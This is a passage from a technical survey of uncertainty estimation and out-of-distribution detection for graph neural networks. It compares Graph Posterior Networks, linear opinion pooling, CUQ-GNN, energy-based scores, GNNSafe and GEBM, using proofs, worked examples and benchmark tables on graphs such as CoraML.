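Stadler and colleagues proved one theorem for each of their three axioms. The first theorem shows that, for a node without neighbours, the evidence for every class tends to zero as the node's features are multiplied by a growing factor $\delta$.

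The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The network divides feature space into finitely many regions, and within each region it computes $z = Vx + a$ for some fixed $V$ and $a$. As $\delta$ grows, the point $\delta x$ moves outwards in a straight line and eventually stays in one region, where $z = \delta V x + a$. Unless $Vx = 0$, the representation also goes to infinity. The density there must approach zero, because it integrates to one and its slope is bounded. If the density kept returning to some fixed height, it would have infinitely many bumps, each with at least a certain width, and their total probability would be infinite. In the example above, an isolated paper at distance 2 has evidence 17.3. Scaling its features to move it to distance 4 would reduce the evidence to 0.04, and moving it to distance 8 would reduce it to about $10^{-12}$.

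The theorem assumes that the rows of $V$ are linearly independent, so that $Vx = 0$ only for a negligible set of inputs. This assumption fails if an extreme input switches off every hidden unit of the encoder. $V$ is then zero, the representation stops changing as the input grows more extreme, and the evidence need not vanish.

The second theorem is that a node's total evidence after diffusion rises whenever a neighbour's own evidence rises. This follows from the formula because every neighbour has a positive weight.

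The third concerns class probabilities. Ignoring the prior, a node's probabilities after diffusion are an average of all nodes' probabilities before diffusion, with each node weighted by its PageRank weight times its evidence. The entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, so ambiguous neighbours make a node's prediction more ambiguous. Entropy also rises if a neighbour shifts probability away from the node's most probable class, as long as that class remains the most probable. The garbled paper got a sensible label because it had almost no evidence, so its own even odds had almost no weight.

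The second and third theorems describe the averaging and would hold even if the densities were badly wrong. Only the first concerns whether the evidence is low where it should be, and it applies to extreme features.

### Results in 2021

Stadler and colleagues compared GPN with 13 other methods on eight graphs. In the feature-perturbation tests, they altered one node at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and compared that node's uncertainty with and without the change. In the leave-out-class test, they withheld some classes, for example three of CoraML's seven, which contain 45% of its papers. The table gives the AUROC of GPN's total evidence, in percent, before and after diffusion.

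| Graph | Left-out classes, before | After | Binary noise, before | After | Gaussian noise, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 81.0 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 55.2 | 100.0 | 56.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 76.6 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 60.5 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 62.2 | 74.8 | 93.1 | 55.8 | 95.5 | 55.9 |

Diffusion helped in every leave-out-class test and hurt in every test with noise. On CoraML, GPN led by about three points on left-out classes, where the best competing score was 83.2%, from a GCN's energy.

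The binary noise was milder than the Gaussian noise but still far from realistic. Each word had a 50% chance of appearing, so an altered CoraML paper contained about 1,440 different words, compared with about 50 in a real one. Fuchsgruber and colleagues later used noise with realistic word frequencies, which is much harder to detect.

### Why no single score serves both tests

Diffusion has the same mixed effect on evidence as on energy. It weakens the signal from scattered noisy nodes. In the worked example, the garbled paper ended up with 11.7 units of evidence, 13% less than the 13.4 units of its neighbours. Ordinary papers in different parts of a graph can easily differ by more than that, so the gap can't be distinguished from natural variation.

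Papers from a withheld field mostly cite one another, so averaging combines their individually weak signals into a steadier one.

A user could raise an alarm when either score is high, but would then get the false alarms of both. Whether an alarm is appropriate also depends on its purpose. With Gaussian noise added to a CoraML paper, GPN still classified it correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with about 18% for a GCN. Low uncertainty after diffusion is therefore reasonable when the user wants to know whether to trust the label, but wrong when the goal is to find corrupted records.

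### When most of the graph is noise

Stadler and colleagues also altered many CoraML papers at once. With Gaussian noise in 80% of the papers, GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5%. Its average epistemic confidence fell steadily as the share of noisy papers grew, unlike the standard networks' confidence.

Weighting by evidence makes this possible. A typical CoraML paper has about five neighbours, so even with 80% of papers altered, there is a 74% chance that the paper or at least one of its neighbours is intact. Diffusion reaches beyond one hop, and the intact papers supply nearly all of the evidence wherever they are. When Stadler and colleagues rewired edges at random instead, GPN's aleatoric uncertainty rose and its average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant.

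A later rerun conflicts with the result for noisy papers. In *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (2024), Damke and Hüllermeier reported an accuracy of only 17.9% for GPN on CoraML with Gaussian noise. They got the same figure with two ways of normalising the edges. This would be surprising if the predictions had drawn on neighbours' evidence, so the rerun may not reflect how GPN is meant to work. Measurements by Fuchsgruber and colleagues in 2024 support the original claim at least for unaltered papers, whose predictions stayed good when other papers were noisy.

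### Which parts of the model matter

In an ablation on CoraML's validation nodes, accuracy without any diffusion was 52.2% and AUROC for left-out classes was 70.1%. Adding diffusion only after training raised these to 77.1% and 78.5%, but calibration was very poor, with an ECE of 30.4%. Training with diffusion gave 81.6% accuracy, an AUROC of 87.3% and an ECE of 12.8%. APPNP, which does not use densities, was better calibrated on these ordinary nodes, with an ECE of 8.5%.

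Diffusing the logarithm of the evidence improved accuracy to 82.9% and ECE to 8.8%, but lowered the AUROC for left-out classes to 70.9%. The more elaborate densities also had a drawback. Using 16 layers in the normalizing flow instead of 10 raised AUROC for binary noise before diffusion from 84.7% to 94.1%, but lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 75.9%.

GPN's performance also depended on the kind of averaging. When Damke and Hüllermeier reran GPN on Amazon Photo, its evidence separated left-out classes with an AUROC of 87.5% under symmetric normalisation and 78.7% under random-walk normalisation. Symmetric diffusion favours well-connected nodes whatever their features, so part of GPN's success on that graph may come from how many links each node has.

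### Features that the encoder throws away

Feature density can only reflect the information the encoder keeps. Hart, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization*, give the example of a network trained to separate papers on support vector machines from papers on neural networks, with papers on reinforcement learning as the unfamiliar class. Phrases such as "actor critic" would identify the reinforcement-learning papers immediately, but they don't help separate the two known classes, so the classification task doesn't train the encoder to preserve them. The encoder may then place a reinforcement-learning paper in the middle of the neural-network papers, where density is high.

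Hart and colleagues proved that the classification term of GPN's loss can even reward this. If the known classes do not overlap and the network is flexible enough, squeezing each class into a tiny ball with enormous density can bring the term as close to zero as one likes. Nothing in the proof prevents unfamiliar nodes from landing in these balls too. The proof leaves out the entropy term, which limits how much evidence is worthwhile, but that term does not encourage the encoder to keep unfamiliar features either. Stadler and colleagues had acknowledged the same weakness, noting that GPN is unlikely to detect unusual features that are irrelevant to the task.

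Diffusion cannot always correct high evidence wrongly assigned to unfamiliar nodes. Hart and colleagues constructed a case in which unfamiliar nodes share a region of feature space with some nodes of a known class and link only to that class and to each other. GPN can classify every known node correctly and still give the unfamiliar ones arbitrarily large evidence. Their neighbours all look familiar too, so averaging over them does not correct the error.

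### A penalty on distance between neighbours

Hart and colleagues proposed adding one of two penalties to the loss:

$$R_D = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{E}} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_\alpha = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{E}} \text{KL}(i \,\|\, j) + \text{KL}(j \,\|\, i)$$

Both sums run over all edges $\mathcal{E}$. The first penalises differences between the representations of linked nodes, and the second penalises differences between their Dirichlet distributions before diffusion. Since the sums include edges between unlabelled nodes, papers from a missing field now affect the training objective directly, and they tend to stay together. But nothing pushes their cluster away from the known ones, and mapping every node to the same point would make the first penalty zero. Hart and colleagues describe the remedy as heuristic.

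AUROC for left-out classes rose from 86.3% to 87.2% on CoraML, from 70.7% to 79.0% on CiteSeer and from 73.9% to 81.8% on PubMed. Much of the gain came from better tuning. On CiteSeer, retuning the entropy weight and the encoder's activation function had already raised AUROC to 78.0%, so the penalty added one of the roughly eight points. On PubMed, it added 3.4 of the 7.9 points. AUROC for detecting misclassified papers on CoraML fell from 81.2% to 75.8%.

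### Is disagreement between neighbours epistemic?

Damke and Hüllermeier objected to a different part of GPN, its treatment of neighbours that disagree. Suppose a node takes its prediction equally from two neighbours that are confident in opposite classes, one with the distribution Dir(100, 10) and the other with Dir(10, 100). GPN averages the counts and gets Dir(55, 55), which represents near certainty that the two classes are equally likely. It thus treats the disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty, as the third axiom requires.

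They argue that whether this is right depends on what would happen if the graph grew. A pixel in a grid never gains neighbours, so more data cannot settle the conflict. Nodes in citation and social networks do gain neighbours, and under a common model of such growth, a graph that becomes 100 times larger gives each existing node about ten times as many. If the new neighbours tend to resemble the node, they will eventually outweigh the misleading one, so the conflict was epistemic.

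Their alternative, LOP-GPN, uses linear opinion pooling, a method from decision analysis for combining the views of experts. It averages the neighbours' densities instead of their counts:

$$Q_v(p) = \sum_u \Pi_{vu}\, Q_u(p)$$

The result is a mixture with one peak for each opinion. GPN's rule turns out to be another known method, log-linear pooling, which multiplies the densities together after raising each to the power of its weight. A product is large only where both densities are reasonably large, so it produces a single compromise between them. The entropy split, in bits, shows the difference:

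| Pooling rule | Result | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging counts (GPN) | Dir(55, 55) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Averaging densities (LOP-GPN) | Peaks near 0.91 and 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The argument about growth is persuasive for a paper that happens to have two misleading citations. It is weaker for a paper that belongs between two fields, because its new neighbours would keep coming from both. Linear pooling doesn't distinguish these cases. If a fifth of a node's neighbours are always predicted with certainty to be in the other class, the mixture has 0.72 bits of epistemic uncertainty however many neighbours the node gains, even though this uncertainty is irreducible by Damke and Hüllermeier's own definition.

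Linear pooling also drops the older axiom that more certain neighbours should have more influence. The average class probability in the mixture is a plain PageRank average of the nodes' own probabilities, so a node with little evidence counts as much as one with a lot. In the worked example, the garbled paper's probability for class 1 would be 80% instead of 93%. In the example of the two friends and the phone, linear pooling would favour Android again.

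### How linear pooling performed

Damke and Hüllermeier tested the models by discarding the most uncertain predictions first and measuring the accuracy of the rest. LOP-GPN matched or beat GPN on all six graphs at almost every rejection rate, except on three graphs when its predictions were ranked by mutual information. In those cases, accuracy dropped among the nodes with the least epistemic uncertainty.

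Mutual information also did poorly at detecting left-out classes on CoraML, with an AUROC of 45.2%, compared with 88.5% for LOP-GPN's aleatoric score. Damke and Hüllermeier's explanation for the drops in accuracy fits this result too. With two classes, an uninformed distribution has 0.28 bits of mutual information, while the mixture of two opposed neighbours has 0.57. A node with neighbours in two known classes can therefore rank as more epistemically uncertain than a node about which nothing is known.

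The software package *probly* illustrates the same tendency on a small artificial graph. LOP-GPN makes all of its errors near the boundaries between clusters, and its epistemic uncertainty is high there. GPN's epistemic uncertainty is spread more evenly, with high values across most of one cluster. LOP-GPN is more useful for deciding which predictions to reject, but being near a boundary is different from being far from the training nodes.

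Linear pooling is also slower, because it needs the PageRank weights themselves and not just their product with the evidence. On the larger graphs, Damke and Hüllermeier kept the weight matrix sparse by moving each node's very small weights on other nodes back to the node itself.

### Message passing before the density

It is hard to know in advance whether conflicts on a given graph are reducible, and a graph may contain both reducible and irreducible ones. *CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) therefore lets the network learn how to combine neighbours. It passes the features through an ordinary graph network, such as a GCN or APPNP, and estimates the class densities on the resulting representations. These densities give the final evidence, with no diffusion afterwards. If two neighbours conflict, the network can learn to place the node either in a low-density region, which raises its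 epistemic uncertainty, or between the classes.

This more flexible approach lacks GPN's guarantees and brings back the weakness of early averaging. On CoraML with Gaussian noise, the APPNP version's evidence had an AUROC of 91.2%, but its accuracy was 26.9%. The noise contaminated the representations, which the densities correctly marked as unfamiliar. By contrast, Stadler and colleagues' GPN gave good labels but almost no warning after diffusion.

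For left-out classes, the same version reached only 78.2% on CoraML, compared with 87.1% for GPN. It classified nodes more accurately than GPN on large graphs. In the leave-out-class test on OGBN-Arxiv, it classified 74.4% of the known papers correctly, compared with 55.4% for GPN in the same experiment, though Stadler and colleagues had reported 73.8% for GPN.

### The whole family on one graph

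In 2026, Meneghini and colleagues reran all these models on PubMed. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of mutual information after all message passing or diffusion.

| Model | Left-out class | Binary noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 76.9 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| GPN with penalty on representations | 76.4 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| GPN with penalty on evidence | 85.7 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| LOP-GPN | 65.1 | 68.9 | 76.7 |
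| CUQ-GNN with APPNP | 64.3 | 61.6 | 99.4 |
| CUQ-GNN with GCN | 59.1 | 55.4 | 94.5 |

Hart and colleagues proposed two penalties, and only the one on evidence helped, although the one on representations follows more directly from their theory. But the evidence penalty made noisy nodes slightly harder to find, as expected, since it pulls a node's evidence towards its neighbours'. The models that were best at finding Gaussian noise were poor at finding the missing class. No model exceeded 69% for binary noise. The comparison did not include GPN's score before diffusion, which did well on such noise in 2021.

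The choice of score mattered almost as much as the choice of model. On the missing class, LOP-GPN scored 78.1% with aleatoric uncertainty, 13 points higher than with epistemic uncertainty, and CUQ-GNN with a GCN gained a similar amount from using total uncertainty. Meneghini and colleagues take this as a reason not to judge epistemic uncertainty by such tests alone. They also found that the epistemic uncertainty of every model in the table stayed roughly constant as an artificial graph grew.

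### Without homophily

GPN assumes that linked nodes should have similar certainty, and Stadler and colleagues did not claim that it would work on heterophilic graphs. Hart and colleagues' penalties rely on the same assumption, since they pull linked nodes together whether or not they belong together. JLDE, which estimates density without diffusion, detected left-out classes better than GPN on Roman Empire but worse on Chameleon and Squirrel, so the assumption fails more on some heterophilic graphs than on others.

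CUQ-GNN could in principle avoid the assumption by using a graph network designed for heterophily. Damke and Hüllermeier tested it only with networks suited to homophilic graphs, on citation and co-purchase data where linked nodes mostly share a class.

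## Energy scores and confidence on extreme inputs

The graph posterior network has to be trained with its densities included. Energy scores need no extra training because they use the outputs of an already trained classifier. But many classifiers become more confident as an input moves far from the training data, and a plain energy score has the same problem.

### Why confidence grows with scale

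Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU network nearly certain of some class. As in the proof about vanishing evidence, an input $x$ multiplied by a growing factor $\delta$ eventually stays in one region where the network is affine. There the score of class $k$ is

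$$f_k(\delta x) = \delta\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The constants $a_k$ stay fixed while the first term grows, so the logit of the class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ exceeds every other logit by a margin that grows without limit. The softmax probability of that class therefore approaches 1.

Suppose a network with two classes has the scores $0.5\delta + 0.1$ and $0.3\delta + 0.3$ along some direction:

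| Scale $\delta$ | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 86% |
| 100 | 50.1 | 30.3 | Over 99.9999% |

The network's prediction is an even split at scale 1. Increasing the scale to 100 changes only the input's size, but it lowers the network's predicted chance of an error to about 1 in 400 million.

The theorem has one condition, that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since it should hold for any normally trained network whose output isn't constant.

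Temperature scaling does not solve the problem. Dividing the scores by 10 lowers the confidence at scale 100 to 88%, but at scale 1,000 the confidence is nearly 100% again. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the predictions on extreme inputs have the highest confidence.

The fault lies in the architecture, since other classifiers don't have it. A radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to stored training points, so all its scores shrink to zero far away. If each stored point's influence falls with distance $r$ as $e^{-s r^2}$, all $K$ class probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the nearest training point is at a distance of at least

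$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{s} \log\frac{a}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}}$$

where $a$ measures how much the classes' weights differ. With two classes, $s = 1$ and $a = 10$, both probabilities are within one percentage point of 50% at any distance beyond 2.5.

A GCN on a fixed graph is piecewise affine too, because averaging over neighbours is linear. But the theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, and binary word features cannot. A typical CoraML paper contains about 50 of the 2,879 words, so its feature vector has a length of about 7. Replacing the features with standard Gaussian noise raises the length to about 54, which is still finite but well outside the range of the training data.

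To reduce overconfidence, Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give every class equal probability on noise images. Confidence stayed high close to those images, so they also searched around each one for the input with the highest confidence and trained on that input. This can work for pixels, which have a limited range, but no set of noise examples covers an unlimited space.

### What energy adds to softmax

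The energy score combines the class scores without turning them into probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energy score is roughly the negative of the largest class score, so it is low when at least one class scores highly. The hope is that high class scores occur mainly near the training data.

Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. The scores (5, 3) and (1, −1) both give class 1 a probability of 88%, but their energies are −5.13 and −1.13. In *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026) state that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged and lowers the energy by that constant. An unfamiliar node that gets low scores for every class can therefore have high energy even when its softmax confidence looks normal.

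Adding the same constant to all of a node's scores changes its energy but not its probabilities. The usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't directly favor low energy near the training nodes. If the energy is lower there, that is a by-product of training.

In the two-class example, the energy is −1.29 at scale 1, −5.25 at scale 10 and −50.1 at scale 100, so the most extreme input looks the most familiar. Energy avoids this problem in directions where every class score falls. With slopes of −0.5 and −0.3, confidence would still approach 1, but the energy would rise. Such directions may be rare when there are many classes. If each of seven slopes were independently as likely to be positive as negative, all seven would be negative in one direction out of 128.

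### A density that cannot exist

Energy comes with a probabilistic interpretation, in which the density of the data at a point $z$ is proportional to $e^{-E(z)}$. Here $z$ is the node's representation just before the final layer, so each class score is $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. A density has to integrate to one, so dividing by the integral of $e^{-E(z)}$ must be possible, and that integral must be finite. Fuchsgruber and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper that it never is:

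1. By the definition of energy, $e^{-E(z)}$ is the sum of $e^{w_k \cdot z + b_k}$ over the classes. Every term is positive, so the integral of the sum is at least the integral of any one term.
2. Pick one class and keep only the points where $w_k \cdot z \ge 0$. These fill half the space, or all of it if $w_k$ is zero.
3. At each of these points the term is at least $e^{b_k}$, a fixed positive number.
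4. A fixed positive number integrated over an infinite volume is infinite.

In one dimension, with the scores $z$ and $-z$, the integral is about 44,000 from −10 to 10 and about 970 million from −20 to 20. Almost all of the supposed data would lie far from the centre, and each equal step outwards would contain more of it than the last.

The proof covers the whole space, but a layer that ends in ReLU produces only non-negative values. The integral over those values is still infinite unless every hidden unit lowers the score of every class.

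### GNNSafe

GNNSafe, which Wu, Chen and colleagues published in 2023, computes the energy from an ordinary graph network's outputs and then diffuses it. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, give one step as

$$e^{(k)} = \alpha\, e^{(k-1)} + (1 - \alpha)\, D^{-1} A\, e^{(k-1)}$$

where $e$ holds the energy of every node and $D^{-1}A$ takes a plain average over each node's neighbours. Suppose the network mistakes a paper from a missing field for a familiar one and gives it an energy of −6, while its neighbours, from the same field, have −2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one step raises the paper's energy to −4. Unlike APPNP, the formula has no restart, so a long run would gradually lose the node's own score. With the two steps that Xu and colleagues use, following the original protocol, at least a quarter of the weight stays on it.

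Diffusion does nothing about overconfidence on extreme inputs, which the network's own feature averaging has by then already spread to neighbouring nodes.

A variant, GNNSafe++, adds a term to the training loss that pushes the energies of ordinary and OOD examples apart. On Twitch, where the network trains on German users and has to flag Spanish, French and Russian ones, the term raised AUROC from 66.8% to 95.4%. But it requires OOD examples during training, and a user who doesn't know what kind of unusual node will appear may not have suitable ones.

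### How much does the diffusion step contribute?

Xu and colleagues measured the contribution of diffusion by scoring the same trained networks with and without it. The networks were not plain GCNs. Each had a second branch that represents a node's scores as a mean plus variations driven by one shared random number, and training included the GNNSafe++ term. The energy uses only the mean. The table gives the change in AUROC due to diffusion, in percentage points, over three runs:

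| Graph | Altered links | Altered features | Left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | +14.5 | +5.4 | −6.7 |
| Amazon Photo | −0.4 | +1.7 | +3.9 |
| Coauthor CS | +1.9 | +1.1 | +1.3 |

Diffusion also added 18.2 points on Twitch and 7.3 on OGBN-Arxiv, where the OOD papers come from later years. Overall, it helped in 9 of 11 settings.

Diffusion helps with altered features in these tests because the altered nodes form a graph of their own, so each has only altered neighbours and averaging steadies the signal. Diffusion still does harm when noisy nodes are scattered among ordinary ones.

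The loss on Cora is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that smoothing within homophilic neighbourhoods averaged away part of the signal from the left-out classes, but diffusion usually helps in such neighbourhoods. On the closely related CoraML, GNNSafe's diffusion raised a plain GCN's AUROC for left-out classes from 89.9% to 91.6%. When Xu and colleagues applied the diffusion step to their second branch alone, without the GCN, it added 0.9 points on Cora and 13.4 on Amazon Photo. The loss may therefore be specific to the combined model.

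With diffusion, the combined model beat the published results of GNNSafe++ on Cora in all three tests, scoring 94.3% against 90.6% for altered links. The random variations did not explain the improvement, since in a separate set of runs the AUROC for altered links was 91.0% without them and 90.8% to 91.2% with them.

### Forcing the energy up far away

Fuchsgruber and colleagues' method, the graph energy-based model (GEBM), tackles the overconfidence directly. It starts from the class scores that a trained GCN produces when run without edges. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to the representations of each class's training nodes, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and adds a penalty to the energy of each class:

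$$\hat{E}(z, k) = -f_k(z) - \gamma \log \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The logarithm of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance from its centre. A class score can grow only linearly, so far enough away the penalty always wins. In the two-class example, let the representation be a single number equal to the scale, let both Gaussians have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and set $\gamma = 1$. Leaving out a constant, the penalty is $(z - 1)^2/8$:

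| Scale | Plain energy | Penalty | Corrected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.29 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 3 | −2.11 | 0.50 | −1.61 |
| 10 | −5.25 | 10.13 | 4.87 |
| 100 | −50.1 | 1,225.1 | 1,175.0 |

The extreme inputs now have by far the highest energy, but at scale 3 the corrected energy is still lower than at the centre of the training data. Multiplying $e^{w_k \cdot z + b_k}$ by the Gaussian raised to the power $\gamma$ gives a multiple of another Gaussian, with mean $\mu_k + \Sigma_k w_k/\gamma$ and covariance $\Sigma_k/\gamma$. Its integral is always finite, so the new density is valid, but its centre has moved away from the training nodes in the direction that raises the class score, which is why the energy at scale 3 is low. In the example the centres move from 1 to 3 and 2.2. A smaller $\gamma$ moves them farther, so the correction guarantees high energy at extreme distances but not at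 moderate ones.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that the class scores and the Gaussian term had a similar range on the training nodes. The proof also requires every covariance to be positive definite, meaning there is some spread in every direction. A full covariance estimated from twenty training papers cannot meet this requirement, because the hidden layer has 64 dimensions. The official code's default settings avoid this problem by estimating only one variance per dimension. As with the graph posterior network, the guarantee concerns extreme representations, so it doesn't apply if an extreme input switches off the hidden units.

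### Independent, local and group energy

GEBM computes three energies from the corrected class energies. Writing $P$ for diffusion over the edges, they are

$$E_I = -\log \sum_k e^{-\hat{E}(z,k)}, \qquad E_L = -\log \sum_k e^{-P[\hat{E}(z,k)]}, \qquad E_G = P[E_I]$$

The independent energy uses no diffusion. The local energy diffuses each class's energy separately and then combines the classes, while the group energy combines the classes first. The order matters when neighbours disagree. Take a node A with corrected scores of (6, 0) for two classes and one neighbour B, and let diffusion average the two nodes equally:

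| Scores of B | Independent energy of A | Local energy of A | Group energy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0), agrees with A | −6.00 | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| (0, 6), conflicts with A | −6.00 | −3.69 | −6.00 |
| (0, 0), unfamiliar | −6.00 | −3.05 | −3.35 |

When B is confident in the other class, averaging the scores gives (3, 3) and the local energy rises. The group energy stays the same because both nodes look familiar and the group score no longer records which class each one resembles. With the same averaging, the local energy is never lower than the group energy, and the gap between them reflects how much class predictions differ within the neighbourhood.

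A soft maximum then combines the three:

$$E_{\text{GEBM}} = \log\left(e^{E_I} + e^{E_L} + e^{E_G}\right)$$

Energies of −12, −12 and −2 combine to about −2, so one high energy is enough to flag a node. In their experiments, however, Fuchsgruber and colleagues added the three energies because this worked better. The sum for that node is −26, which makes it look more familiar than a node with −6 on all three, whose sum is −18. Both ways of combining the energies provably give a valid density.

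Fuchsgruber and colleagues also used the corrected energies to compute the evidence that they averaged over the edges in their experiment with noisy papers. The pseudo-count for class $k$ is $e^{-\hat{E}(z,k)}$, and adding a prior to the diffused counts gives the formula of the graph posterior network. At scale 100 in the example, the correction lowers the evidence for class 1 from about $6 \times 10^{21}$ to practically zero. The user can also keep the GCN's ordinary predictions and use GEBM only for uncertainty, which leaves the GCN's calibration unchanged.

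### Results on CoraML

In the main tests, Fuchsgruber and colleagues removed the OOD nodes and their edges from the training graph and put them back afterwards. When they replaced the features of half the CoraML papers with Gaussian noise, plain energy from a GCN had an AUROC of 25.7%, GNNSafe 35.3% and GEBM 86.4%. The closest competitor, HEAT, reached 76.0%; it also corrects the energy but has to train its corrections. On Coauthor CS, a network of researchers, plain energy had an AUROC of 28.8% and GEBM 90.0%.

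The table shows the effect of each GEBM component separately, with AUROC in percent. In the realistic-noise test, words appear at their usual frequencies. In the low-homophily test, the OOD nodes are the half of the graph's nodes with the smallest share of neighbours in their own class.

| Energy | Left-out classes | Realistic noise | Binary noise | Gaussian noise | Low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
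| Plain GCN energy | 89.9 | 67.3 | 58.6 | 25.7 | 71.2 |
| Independent | 81.8 | 87.1 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 69.0 |
| Local | 87.5 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 63.1 | 81.3 |
| Group | 92.8 | 55.5 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 71.8 |
| GEBM without the Gaussian term | 92.2 | 75.9 | 72.3 | 1.2 | 74.3 |
| GEBM | 91.6 | 77.7 | 94.5 | 86.4 | 76.7 |

Group energy is best at detecting left-out classes, independent energy at detecting noise of every kind, and local energy at detecting papers whose neighbours belong to other classes. GEBM never comes first in this table, but it does not do very badly in any column, which is the reason to use it when the type of unusual node is unknown. A user who expected only scattered, corrupted records would do better with the independent energy.

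Without the Gaussian term, AUROC for Gaussian noise drops to 1.2%, well below the plain energy's 25.7%. Removing the edges probably explains the difference. In an ordinary GCN, noisy papers also lower the energy of their neighbours, which partly mixes ordinary and noisy papers in the ranking and moves AUROC towards 50%. Without edges, only the noisy papers are affected by this overconfidence, and the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

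Fuchsgruber and colleagues summarise the comparison with average ranks, weighted so that left-out classes, noise and structural changes count equally. A score that combines all three energies ranked first among these variants on seven of eight graphs. However, ranks can obscure large failures, because a score in last place gets the same rank whether it is slightly worse than the others or completely inverted. On Amazon Computers, the version without the Gaussian term had a better average rank than GEBM, 2.2 against 3.1, although its AUROC for Gaussian noise was 0.1%.

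### Where GEBM is weak

GEBM reached only 57.7% on CoraML when the OOD nodes had low PageRank, but that test mostly favors methods that use symmetric diffusion. Heterophily is a more serious limit, because diffusion on heterophilic graphs makes ordinary nodes look unusual. Fuchsgruber and colleagues restricted the method to homophilic graphs.

The underlying network also matters a great deal. The table gives AUROC on CoraML, in percent, for four types of network. GIN adds up the representations of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, and GraphSAGE uses separate weights for a node and its neighbours.

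| Network | Left-out classes, plain energy | Left-out classes, GEBM | Gaussian noise, plain energy | Gaussian noise, GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.9 | 91.6 | 26.4 | 86.6 |
| Graph attention network | 90.2 | 85.0 | 44.1 | 76.5 |
| GIN | 76.5 | 80.7 | 42.8 | 53.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 74.0 | 77.3 | 42.2 | 54.7 |

Fuchsgruber and colleagues describe GEBM as effective on all of these, but the results are mixed. It beats the plain energy on Gaussian noise every time, but an AUROC of 54% is barely better than chance. On binary noise, its AUROC was also only about 52% with GIN and GraphSAGE, compared with 94% with the GCN. With the graph attention network, it made detection of left-out classes worse.

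They also tried limiting how much each layer of a GCN can stretch its input. This did not fix the plain energy, whose AUROC for Gaussian noise was between 2.6% and 17.9%, because smaller weights slow the growth of the class scores but don't stop it. GEBM reached 99.6% on the same noise at every limit they tried, but with the tightest limit its AUROC for left-out classes fell to 14.1%.

### A much less favourable comparison

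Xu and colleagues ran GEBM on the tests that GNNSafe's authors had designed, and it did far worse than GNNSafe in most of them. These are AUROCs in percent:

| Test | GNNSafe | GEBM |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, altered links | 87.5 | 61.1 |
| Cora, altered features | 93.4 | 72.4 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| Twitch, users in other languages | 66.8 | 44.4 |
| OGBN-Arxiv, later papers | 71.1 | 52.8 |

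A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause. Xu and colleagues checked their version against the official code on one of these tests, and the two ranked the nodes almost identically (correlation 0.994). However, their comparison of GEBM with GNNSafe uses their own runs for GEBM and published figures for GNNSafe.

A better explanation is how the tests change the data. In the altered-links test, nodes keep their ordinary features but get random neighbours. GEBM's independent energy ignores edges, so it cannot detect this change. A normal GCN averages the features of unrelated papers, which tends to make its class scores less distinct and raise the energy. In the altered-features test, each node gets a random mixture of existing nodes' features. This mixture lies between ordinary nodes, not far outside them, so the Gaussian penalty may barely change.

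GEBM's advantage is therefore clearest on the extreme inputs that its correction targets. The original GEBM paper's claim that the method is reliable across many kinds of change holds for the paper's own seven tests but not for this second set.

### Energy after GEBM

Recent methods mostly change how the network is trained or what its representation contains. Wang, Qiu and Huang list several, including NODESAFE, which constrains the energy scores; GOLD, which trains with synthetic OOD representations; and DeGEM (2025), which builds an energy model over several hops for heterophilic graphs.

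Their own method, TIDE (2026), starts from the idea that a graph network can be overconfident because it relies on a shortcut. If a paper's links alone usually predict its field, the network may classify a paper with garbled text confidently because its links look normal. TIDE therefore trains three networks. One uses features $X$ and edges $A$ together and produces the representation $Z$ that TIDE uses for classification and detection. The other two use only features or only edges, and are meant to absorb the shortcuts. The design rests on splitting the information about the label $Y$ into three parts:

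$$I(X, A; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y \mid Z) + I(A; Y \mid Z)$$

Wang and colleagues derive this equation by requiring $X$ and $A$ to be independent once $Z$ is known, but that requirement does not guarantee the equation holds. Suppose $X$ and $A$ are independent coin flips, the label records whether they differ, and $Z$ is empty. The two coins together determine the label, so the left side is one bit. Neither coin alone gives any information about the label, so every term on the right is zero. The missing bit is the kind of joint information that TIDE is supposed to capture. Since the method uses the equation only as a guide for its training loss, this flaw weakens the theory more than the experiments.

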